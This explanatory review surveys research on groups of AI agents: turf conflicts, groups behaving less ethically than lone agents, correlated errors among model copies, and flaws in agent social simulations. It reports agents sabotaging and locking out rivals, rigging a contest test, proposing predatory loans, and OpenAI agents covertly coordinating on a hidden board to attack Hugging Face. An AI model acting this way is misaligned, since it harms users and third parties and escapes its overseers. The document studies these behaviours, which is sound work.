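In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program. Each had instructions to use a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours per episode, ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted the outcomes into four kinds:

- Force: an agent locks the others out of the system.
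- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree on a way to settle the matter.
- Unsettled: the conflict is still going on at the end.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, shut rivals out and disguised their own programs to protect them. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes ended in a truce.

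That figure describes how the episodes ended but gives little information about how the agents behaved before then. Anthropic notes that agents running on Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace. A more capable agent can win a fight faster, so capability alone doesn't make a group more peaceful.

A truce may not serve the users either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a contest over whose version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The winner had looked for a test that would seem neutral but favour its own language. In other episodes, the agents removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This was probably better, since only the users could say which language they wanted.

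The agents in the experiment had incompatible orders and misread one another's motives. The result looks like a turf war, but they had no budget, status or future independence to defend, so neither Downs's explanation nor Wilson's fits it well. Two decorators could have the same fight if their clients had ordered different colours for the same wall, even if neither cared about owning the wall. Anthropic suspects that the older models did badly because they failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Anderson points to training, and expects that if it makes agents more eager to finish their tasks, ever smaller mistakes in their instructions could start conflicts.

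These explanations are easy to separate. If the agents fight because they misunderstand one another, telling them at the start that their orders conflict should prevent most of the sabotage. An experimenter could test for territorial behaviour by giving all three agents the same target language. An agent that still destroyed the others' work so that its own version survived would be defending territory.

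In another of Anthropic's experiments, some agents divided up the code peacefully. Groups of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few were accepted, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had most of their changes accepted, mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with a fair amount of shared work.

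Anthropic compares the separate files to the silos of human organisations. But programmers often divide up files so that they don't get in one another's way, and this is a problem only if the project suffers. Since the games were bad with every model, the experiment can't show whether the division did any harm. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference.

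### Agents that do not ask

Huang and colleagues tested whether an agent's role can stop it from asking an obvious question. They gave GPT-4o ambiguous requests, such as a trip to Springfield, a name several cities share. On its own, the model always asked what the user meant. They then put it in small groups where one agent interpreted the request and others made the bookings or placed the trades. The interpreting agent never asked in any of the four scenarios, each run three times. It chose one of the Springfields for the traveller and treated an unspecified "trade" as an order to buy.

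Limits on communication, rather than working in a group, may explain why the first agent didn't ask the user about the ambiguity. The model working alone replied to the user, whereas the first agent in the group could send its output only to the agents that carried out the plan. Each agent also spoke only once, so any question from the first agent would have gone to agents that knew less than it did. The agents that made the bookings did report back to the user and didn't ask either, but the ambiguity was already resolved in the plan they received.

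The planner may have failed to ask the user questions simply because it had no way to contact them. To find out whether the role or the group matters, researchers could give a single agent the planner's prompt and let it answer the user directly. If it still doesn't ask, the prompt is the cause. If it does, they could put it back in the group and give it a way to contact the user.

Another of Huang and colleagues' tests is closer to Merton's theory. Three agents managed a user's shares, with protecting the user's money as their first objective and following the user's strategy as their second. When the strategy was to "never sell under any circumstances", the agents kept the shares through four rounds of increasingly bad news in all three runs. When the user instead told them, wrongly, to hold the shares because a takeover was coming, in all six runs they held for two rounds and sold in the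 third.

The agents could therefore give up a mistaken belief, at least once the evidence was overwhelming, but they would not break an absolute ban. Like Balchen's officials, they followed a rule at the expense of its purpose, but they had no careers to protect and had only just read the rule, so the cause Merton identified was absent. It isn't clear that they were wrong to obey. A human broker who sold a client's shares against an explicit order could be in serious trouble, and would be wiser to telephone the client. A single agent might also have obeyed the ban, but Huang and colleagues did not test one.

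### The packer who picks

Huang and colleagues used a simulated warehouse to look for agents that abandon their roles. A "Picker" moved items from the shelves to a waiting area, and a "Packer" shipped them. Each agent gained 10 points for every operation it completed and lost 0.1 for every idle second. The Packer worked faster, so it often had nothing to pack.

The Packer took over some of the picking in nine of ten runs with gemini-2.5-flash, but never with gpt-4o-mini. In one gpt-4o-mini run, the Packer's score fell to −18.8, the penalty for at least 188 seconds of waiting. Huang and colleagues suggest that a stronger model pursues rewards more flexibly. That may be true, but the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than strength.

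It is also debatable which of the two models failed. Huang and colleagues count leaving the role as the failure, but many warehouse managers would object more to a packer who stood idle for three minutes while a colleague struggled to keep up. But only one agent could pick at a time, so the Packer who tried to help may have been in the Picker's way. By Huang and colleagues' own definition, leaving a role is a failure only if the group performs worse as a result. Total shipments would show whether the switch helped, but the test recorded only whether a switch occurred.

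### Better business, worse ethics

The strongest evidence that agents behave differently in an organisation concerns ethics. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with groups running on the same model. The researchers, from Anthropic and the AI safety training programme MATS, define an "AI organisation" as a group of agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal.

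The researchers used 12 tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics. Ten were consulting jobs, each based on a case in which a US federal agency had penalised a company. Other language models scored the proposals for business value and for compliance with the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The other two tasks were to write programs, one to recommend news articles and one to choose which hospital patients to treat. The researchers ran these programs and measured the results.

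In one consulting job, a bank wanted to earn more from its loans and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poor. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target these customers and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. A group of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding customers through low-income postcodes and offering them loans that encouraged repeated refinancing, along with paperwork to satisfy regulators. Shen and colleagues report that, on scales from 0 to 1, the single agent averaged 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the group averaged 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

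Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a top ethics score, but this accounts for only about 22 per cent of the difference in ethics across the consulting jobs. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which came from groups also judged the groups' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

In the hospital task, the program selected which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Groups of Opus 4.1 agents scored 0.16 higher than single agents on cost and 0.15 lower on ethics, because their programs missed more cases.

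A follow-up by some of the same researchers, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gives exact figures for the dilemma. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The agents' two goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. If the program treats *n* patients, the average cost is

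(4,000*n* + 500(100 − *n*)) / 100 = 500 + 35*n*

so the budget pays for only 14 treatments. Even a program that never made a mistake would miss half the sepsis cases. At the other extreme, a program that treats everybody gets a perfect safety score at $4,000 a patient. The agents therefore had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and the ethics score shows which one they chose. It doesn't show whether they found the best compromise.

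The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Shen and colleagues repeated the tasks with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent:

| Groups' ethics score minus single agents' | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten consulting jobs | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |

The follow-up found that more capable models did not consistently reduce the problem. On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for groups than for single agents with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested. It was about 35 points lower with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and only 1 point lower with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. GPT-4.1 showed little gap in Shen and colleagues' study, but only because single agents also scored badly on ethics.

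### Why the groups behaved worse

One possible reason is lost context. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to limit misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the top 50 articles, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent. The second agent called its ranking a "priority score", so it may have thought it was listing articles for a fact-checker, which would make the error a misunderstanding rather than an ethical lapse.

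Lost context does not seem to explain the whole gap in safety between groups and agents working alone. Srinivasan and colleagues gave every agent in groups of one manager and eight programmers a document on the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, the document raised the safety score by 15 percentage points on average, while working alone raised it by 24. But the agents given the document did not test the finished program more often or discover more problems. The document seems to have made them more cautious within their own parts of the work.

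Sharing context can also lead agents to duplicate work. Huang and colleagues had three agents write a market report and compared groups in which only the manager saw the client's request with groups in which all the agents did. When the request suited two writers better than three, sharing it with all the agents raised the average score for duplicated work from 4.3 to 7 out of 10. With the clearest request, sharing made no difference.

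Narrow instructions are a second possible explanation. In the consulting groups, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those that searched the web or projected revenue did not. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix problems anywhere. This did not reliably help. Making one programmer the safety lead worked much better on the sepsis task, with an average gain of 26 points, although the results varied by model.

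Darley and Latané would have predicted this result, since a duty that eight agents share is easier to leave to someone else. But the narrow-instructions explanation also fits. Checking the whole system was the safety lead's assigned job, while for the other programmers it was a general duty on top of a module they had to finish. Agents that each did exactly what their task description specified would produce the same result, even if they had no sense of responsibility to dilute.

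A third explanation is that agents excluded objectors, which clearly happened in the consulting groups. Some agents ignored emails about ethics and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. But this can't explain the gap in Srinivasan and colleagues' software groups, because the programmers there couldn't message one another. In Shen and colleagues' software groups, agents had to approve one another's work, and the problem was that they did so too readily. One agent approved a strategy that maximised misinformation, even though it had written a more balanced one itself.

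Srinivasan and colleagues favour the fourth explanation, diffused responsibility. They had a model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. A group of nine has nine chances to do each of these, yet with Mythos Preview the groups did all three less often than a single agent. The researchers then estimated how much of the single agent's advantage remained among runs that were alike in these respects:

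| Runs alike in | Single agent's advantage on safety (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the model | 0.241 |
| Testing | 0.184 |
| Testing and noticing harm | 0.168 |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 0.039 |

The three behaviours together account for 84 per cent of the advantage, and attempts to fix the problem account for most of that. This is good evidence about where the groups went wrong but weaker evidence about why, since an agent may leave a problem alone either because it expects others to act or because the problem lies outside its instructions. The model that labelled the transcripts also knew each run's result, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support each label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

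The number of bystanders would be a better test, because that is what Darley and Latané varied. Shen and colleagues found mixed results on group size. With Opus 4.1, groups of two, four and eight agents all had lower ethics scores than single agents, but larger groups did no worse than smaller ones. With Opus 4.5, ethics scores fell as groups grew. But a larger group also divides the work into smaller pieces, so this test can't separate the effect of shared responsibility from that of narrower instructions. An experimenter could keep one agent's task the same and change only how many colleagues it believes could also test the finished program. Shehata and Li named their study after the bystander effect, but their models saw the invented crowd's answers, whereas Darley and Latané's students could not tell what the others were doing.

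Some of the change may come from discussion itself. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on moral dilemmas about directly harming one person to help a larger number. All six judged the harm more acceptable after discussing it in pairs or groups of three than when they reasoned alone, even though they had no work to divide. Human groups shift in the same direction, but the study found that they do so for different reasons, so the similarity is limited to the outcome.

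A real incident shows that agents can also join in something they know is wrong. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately set up a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026), the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 active agents joined the attack once agents on the board had found a way to carry it out. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but thought that helping the others would be useful.

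Lost context can't explain this. Diffused responsibility in its usual sense can't either, because it describes bystanders who fail to act, and these agents took part. One agent cited its peers' participation, which is closer to conformity. Anderson adds that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have encouraged bad behaviour that had started before they met.

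## Why copies of one model fail together

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could read one another's messages, so some may have joined in because others had. But agents can also make the same bad decision without any contact, because they share a model, a prompt or a context. Conformity, information cascades and groupthink can't explain this correlated behaviour, because they all require group members to influence one another.

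### Many draws from the same odds

Anthropic observed several likely cases of copies failing together. When 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group told to make something impressive, over half the agents built one of two kinds of program. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

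A language model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Copies with the same prompt therefore draw from the same probabilities. If "mvp-game-loop" had a probability of 60 per cent, about 18 of 30 agents would choose it even with no contact between them. Thirty human programmers would each bring their own habits to the choice. The prisoner's dilemma is a less certain example, because those agents could communicate and may have influenced one another.

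*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), a study of about 53,000 games between copies of the same model, found that identical reasoning helped when the players needed to make the same choice and hurt when they needed to make different ones. Suppose two copies must divide two jobs without talking. If each tossed a coin, they would pick the same job half the time, but if both reason that the first job is more urgent, they will pick the same job every time. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this the "symmetry trap".

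### The effective number of agents

Averages and votes improve on individual judgements only when the individuals make different errors, which can then cancel out. Suppose two models are each right 70 per cent of the time. Each copy of the first model independently has a 70 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, so a majority vote among 25 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time. Copies of the second model all get the same 70 per cent of questions right, so a vote among any number of them will still be right only 70 per cent of the time.

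Real models fall between these extremes. The correlation ρ between two agents' errors, measured over many questions, shows where. It is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. If each agent's error has variance σ² and every pair of agents has the same correlation, the average of *n* agents has variance

σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

The average of *m* independent agents has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the formula that Bertalanič and Fortuna applied to debating agents:

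*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, the formula gives an effective number of 100/30.7, or about 3.3. Adding 900 more agents would raise this by less than 0.1, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.9 |
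|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| No limit | No limit | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The formula leaves out any bias that applies to every question. If all the agents overestimate everything by a tenth, their average will also be a tenth too high, however many agents there are.

### What researchers have measured

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from agents that had not yet interacted. They gave 15 fairly small models 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated, in the style of "How many piano tuners work in Chicago?" The errors of two copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.91, which makes 30 copies equivalent to 1.1 independent agents. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by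 1.7 per cent, whereas averaging 30 independent answers with no shared bias on any question would have reduced it by at least 74 per cent.

On any single question, the copies' deviations from the model's usual answer were unrelated, as expected of separate random draws. The high correlation arose because the usual answer was too high on some questions and too low on others, and every copy shared that error.

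More capable models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all copies. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models read the opening of a cooperative card game, Hanabi, and infer which of two hint conventions each player was using. GPT-5.4-mini misread 32 per cent of the players it had evidence about, and Claude Opus 5.5 misread 11 per cent. The chance that three copies of a model would all misread the same player was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 9 per cent for Opus 5.5. If the copies' errors had been independent, those figures would have been 3.4 and 0.15 per cent. By a related measure, based on how often all three copies fail, three copies of Opus 5.5 were equivalent to 1.11 independent observers. Letting the model reason for much longer barely changed that number.

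Different models also share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, 2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 independent judges. Li, Yu and Li (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026) used 32 models on the same kind of task and found they were worth only 2.0 to 2.2 independent judges.

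Replacing copies with different models reduces shared failures much more reliably than choosing models from different companies. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the correlation fell from 0.91 between copies to 0.59 between different models, but models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families. Kohli found a correlation of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Kim and colleagues did find more shared errors among models from the same company, but also among more accurate models regardless of company.

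Similar outputs may be a better sign that two models will fail together than a shared maker. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by measuring how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by two models' texts. On separate tests, the pairs that wrote least alike had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that wrote most alike, though the overall association was modest.

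These correlations don't establish that similar training caused the errors. A misleading question or a mistake in the answer key would also make models fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged about 5.5 per cent of their answers as possibly wrong, too few to explain most of the pattern. Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar extent, and the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. How hard the questions are for people therefore explains little of the correlation, but some questions may be hard for models in ways that they are not for people.

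### Votes and second opinions

A vote among copies of one model makes the model's most likely answer nearly certain to win, so voting corrects random errors but makes systematic ones more frequent. If each copy has a 60 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, a vote among 101 copies will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If that chance is 40 per cent and the copies that err all give the same wrong answer, the vote will be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

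Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculated the error that remains however large a committee becomes. In their model, each agent has a hidden score and votes according to whether the score passes a cutoff. If each agent is right with probability *p* and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the majority's error approaches

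Φ(−Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*) / √ρ)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Nine independent agents that are each right 80 per cent of the time would produce a wrong majority about 2 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.6, roughly what Li and Hai measured between model families, even an unlimited number of agents would be wrong about 14 per cent of the time. For repeated runs of the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs made almost no difference.

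A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. On 98.4 per cent of questions at least one model was right, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Unanimity is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, whereas the figure would have been about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent.

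Using a second copy as a reviewer has the same weakness. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 tasks. An independent reviewer that misses one mistake in ten would let 1 through. In the Hanabi test, when one copy of Opus 5.5 misread a player, the others did too 78 per cent of the time. A reviewer that shared the agent's mistakes at that rate would let about 8 through. Real reviewing may go better, because spotting a mistake is sometimes easier than avoiding it. A second copy can also catch a random slip, but it is least likely to catch a misunderstanding that both copies share.

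Copies can also fail together because they share context. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent writing tests for a program can inherit the programmer's misunderstanding by reading the code or the explanation that came with it. The tests then pass even though both agents have misread the customer's request. Giving the tester only the original request should help, but if both agents use the same model, their errors may still be partly correlated.

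Shared errors are harmful when one agent is supposed to cover for another, but they help when every agent must be right. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two judgements that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time:

| The task fails if | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both judgements are wrong | 4% | 20% |
| Either judgement is wrong | 36% | 20% |

A reviewer belongs in the first row. Two agents that each build an essential half of a product belong in the second row, so running them on the same model could make the product more reliable.

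### People fail together too

People with the same schooling can share a blind spot. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which students independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Banks that use the same risk model may all approve the same bad loans without consulting one another. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes three analysts who write different arguments that a firm will default. Because all three rely on the same credit-rating report, they provide only one piece of evidence, though they appear to provide three.

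In Kohli's comparison, a panel of ten people was equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, while the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5. So people's errors also overlapped, but less than the models' did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because the "right" answer was whatever the majority of them had chosen.

In human groups, contact may contribute more to shared errors than a common method does. Beaumaster and Schrater analysed 6,608 forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament. Forecasters randomly assigned the same training shared no more errors than those assigned different training. Pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, though people may not have joined teams at random. Sharing a training course is also a much weaker common influence than sharing a model.

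Organisations can become more alike by adopting AI. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. If all the firms had used one model's ranking, 75 per cent would have received none. When each firm used a model picked at random, about 20 per cent received none. Some of them may have been poor candidates, but an applicant whom the models wrongly reject has fewer second chances than if the firms judged applicants independently.

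### Telling correlation from influence

Three changes to an experiment can help to separate agents that merely share a model from agents that influence one another.

| Change | Agents only share a model | Agents influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same agents without contact | They agree as much as before | They agree less |
| Mix in different models | They agree less | Much of the agreement may survive |
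| Swap their messages for ones from unrelated runs | They agree as much as before | They agree less, or follow the new messages |

The no-contact control is the most important. For the game-building agents, it would mean starting 30 agents on separate machines, with no shared code or forum, and counting the branch names. Blocking messages isn't enough, because agents can also react to the same file or web page. Anderson warns that a harmful feature of a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once, even if nothing spreads from one agent to another.

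Fortuna and Bertalanič used this control in a study of debate between agents. Three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93 per cent, so contact did bring the answers closer together. It did not explain why they were wrong, because the error that all copies shared hardly changed, and agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much.

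An agent may also change its mind because someone asks it to think again. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) therefore compares agents that see another participant's estimate with agents that are only asked to reconsider. Influence and correlation can occur together. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) found that agents built on related models often succeeded and failed together even when they worked alone, and that debating or passing answers along a chain often strengthened this pattern.

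Mixing models is informative only if the models err differently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from a different family shared no fewer errors with the model it was meant to complement. Researchers should therefore first measure how correlated the models' errors are. They can also vary the prompt. In the Hanabi test, most copies answered "A" when they had no evidence about a player, apparently because the prompt listed that convention first. Swapping the labels for half the copies removed this shared bias, although the teams still did worse than teams with independent errors would have.

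Swapping messages keeps the amount of contact the same but makes its content irrelevant. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) used a similar comparison on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. After commenting on a post, agents were as likely to move away from its content as towards it, almost the same pattern as a random baseline. Similar posts probably appeared because the agents were writing about the same events, though someone who saw only the similarity might have concluded that an idea was spreading.

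### Other differences between agents and people

A new colleague usually brings experience that the rest of the group lacks, but a copied agent brings none. A copy made halfway through a task also carries over any mistake the original has already made. Adding copies therefore doesn't give the group more sources of information. When Bara had agents write up to 32 reports on the same evidence and combined them as if they were independent, the resulting range of estimates became much too narrow. It contained the true value 94 per cent of the time with one report, but only 26 per cent of the time with 32.

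Resetting an agent erases what it learned from the consequences of its actions. A shopkeeper who has lived through a price war may hesitate to start another, but a reset agent has no memory of the war, so the threat of another can deter it only if its prompt describes the danger.

Limited memory also prevents processes that take years in people. Merton's officials became attached to rules over their careers, and Janis's advisers became loyal to one another by working together. An agent that starts each task afresh has no such history and cannot remember who broke a promise. Developers can restore some of this history with a shared log. But unlike people, who remember the same meeting differently, all the copies that read the log can be misled by one false entry.

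Reputation makes people careful, because known liars lose business and people who say foolish things lose respect. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. This removes both a deterrent to lying and a reason to conform. A rating system could partly replace reputation, but an owner can give a badly rated agent a new name. Ratings would also work differently for copies of one model, because evidence that one copy lies is a reason to distrust others with similar prompts.

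The effort that communication takes affects how a group should divide its work. People hold meetings because explaining a plan usually takes much less time than carrying it out. Agents mostly lack this advantage, but writing another report takes them almost no effort compared with what it takes a person. A ten-page objection from an agent is therefore very weak evidence that the matter is important to it, unlike the same objection from a human colleague.

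Finally, training can change a whole population at once. New norms spread among people gradually, and some people resist them, which leaves a minority who may object if a norm turns out to be harmful. A new version of a model changes every agent that users switch to it. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to others, and that this played an important part in the Hugging Face attack. There is no public evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. Retraining can remove a bad habit just as widely, as it did when Claude Opus 4.8 stopped forming cartels, whereas a company changing its culture has to persuade its employees one by one.

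## Whether the experiments measure social behaviour

Agents that share a model can seem to influence one another when they don't. An experiment can also mislead if the prompt tells the agents how to behave, or if the agents recognise a famous study and reproduce its result. In either case, the agents' outcome could match a human group's without any social behaviour.

### Validity, demand effects and baselines

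A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A conformity test lacks it if the agents agree only because the prompt asks them to. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* that believable dialogue does not establish construct validity, because a model can reproduce how people talk without having the mental states that cause people's decisions.

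Psychologists face a related problem with human participants, who may act to suit a study's purpose if they guess it. Psychologists call this a demand effect. According to *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), Martin Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only among people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. Experimenters often hide their purpose with a cover story, but this is harder with a language model whose training data may include the original study and several textbook accounts of it.

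A claim that agents behave like people also needs a human baseline and a rule for how close the match must be. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) fixes a margin in advance and accepts a match only if the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. Finding no significant difference would not be enough, because small, noisy experiments rarely find one.

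In the ultimatum game, for example, one player offers a share of a sum, and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. People offer 40 per cent on average, and Bin Tareaf's margin is 5 points either way, which gives a range of 35 to 45. A model that offers 38 per cent on average, with an interval of 36 to 40, passes. With an interval of 31 to 45 it fails, even though its offers do not differ significantly from people's.

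Even when agents match people's average behaviour, they can differ in how much they vary, and that difference can matter to a group. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, argue that models tend to act as an "average persona" and vary less than people do. They reviewed 21 simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly checked how much the agents' behaviour varied.

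Sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 threshold model illustrates why variety within a group matters. Suppose each of 100 people will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined, and these thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If everyone had the average threshold of about 50, nobody would start.

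### The PIMMUR audit

The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* audits 576 studies that used groups of language-model agents to study social behaviour. The studies come from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. PIMMUR is an acronym for six principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
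| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures that the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and update what they learn | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents cannot tell what the study is testing | 37.7% |
| Realism | Comparisons with people use human data, not only a theoretical model | 36.1% |

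The auditors found that 91.1 per cent of the studies broke at least one principle and only 14 studies met all six. Each percentage in the table leaves out studies that did not report enough information to judge, so actual compliance is probably lower. The 91.1 per cent figure does not measure how serious the faults were, since a careful study that compared its agents only with a mathematical model would count the same as one whose prompt dictated the result.

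To test unawareness, the auditors gave the instructions from each study to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the study was about. The models identified the experiment in 65.2 per cent of cases. Recognition varied widely by topic:

| Topic | Cases in which models identified the experiment |
|---|---|
| Bargaining games | 95% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 91% |
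| Conformity and peer influence | 84% |
| Markets and prices | 62% |
| Group deliberation | 44% |
| Crowd movement | 8% |

Studies of free-riding and conformity are therefore among the most exposed to this problem. In a pilot with earlier models such as GPT-4o, the average was 50.8 per cent, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models improve. That is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so a different mix of studies may explain some of the increase. Running the older models on all 576 studies would show whether it does.

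The same six models also judged whether each study's prompts steered the agents towards the result. On average they flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 per cent. The auditors compared these judgements with human ones on 33 simulations from 20 papers. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for the best two models, with a mean of 0.49. The models often treated an assigned personality as steering when people considered it a legitimate way to make agents differ. The 50.6 per cent figure is therefore a rough estimate.

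Some steering is also hard to avoid. In *Too Human to Model*, Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) imagine 100 agents discussing whether to adopt a new technology. Left alone, the agents might chat about the weather or never finish, so the designer limits the conversation and tells the agents to evaluate the technology. They argue that each such step moves the simulation from "modelling decisions" towards "staging decisions".

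A model can recognise an experiment without changing its behaviour, just as a person can recognise a sales technique and still buy the product. In a separate session, Bin Tareaf asked models to name the experiments and found that their answers did not predict how they behaved. But the PIMMUR audit found agents that cited the theory under test while deciding what to do. Recognition is therefore a good reason to run further tests, but does not by itself invalidate a result.

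### Five experiments, rerun

The auditors reran five published experiments after changing the features that broke their principles.

| Experiment | Main change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news among 30 agents | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | Share of believers fell from 56% to 33% |
| Friends and enemies among three agents | Agents inferred relationships from conversation | Balanced relationships fell from 61% to 34% |
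| A message passed along 15 agents | Removed an instruction to be accurate | The message lost its meaning faster |
| Herding on multiple-choice questions | Conversation replaced a count of others' answers | Herding weakened |
| Growth of a friendship network | Conversation replaced a list of friend counts | The pattern survived |

The fake-news rerun is the clearest case of a prompt influencing the result. The original prompt told agents that people often exhibit confirmation bias and that they should do the same. Agents repeated this instruction in their reasoning and believed the story. Without it, many asked for independent verification, but a third still ended up believing the story, so the instruction caused only part of the effect. The message experiment has a similar fault, because its instruction to be accurate discourages the changes in rumours that it was meant to study.

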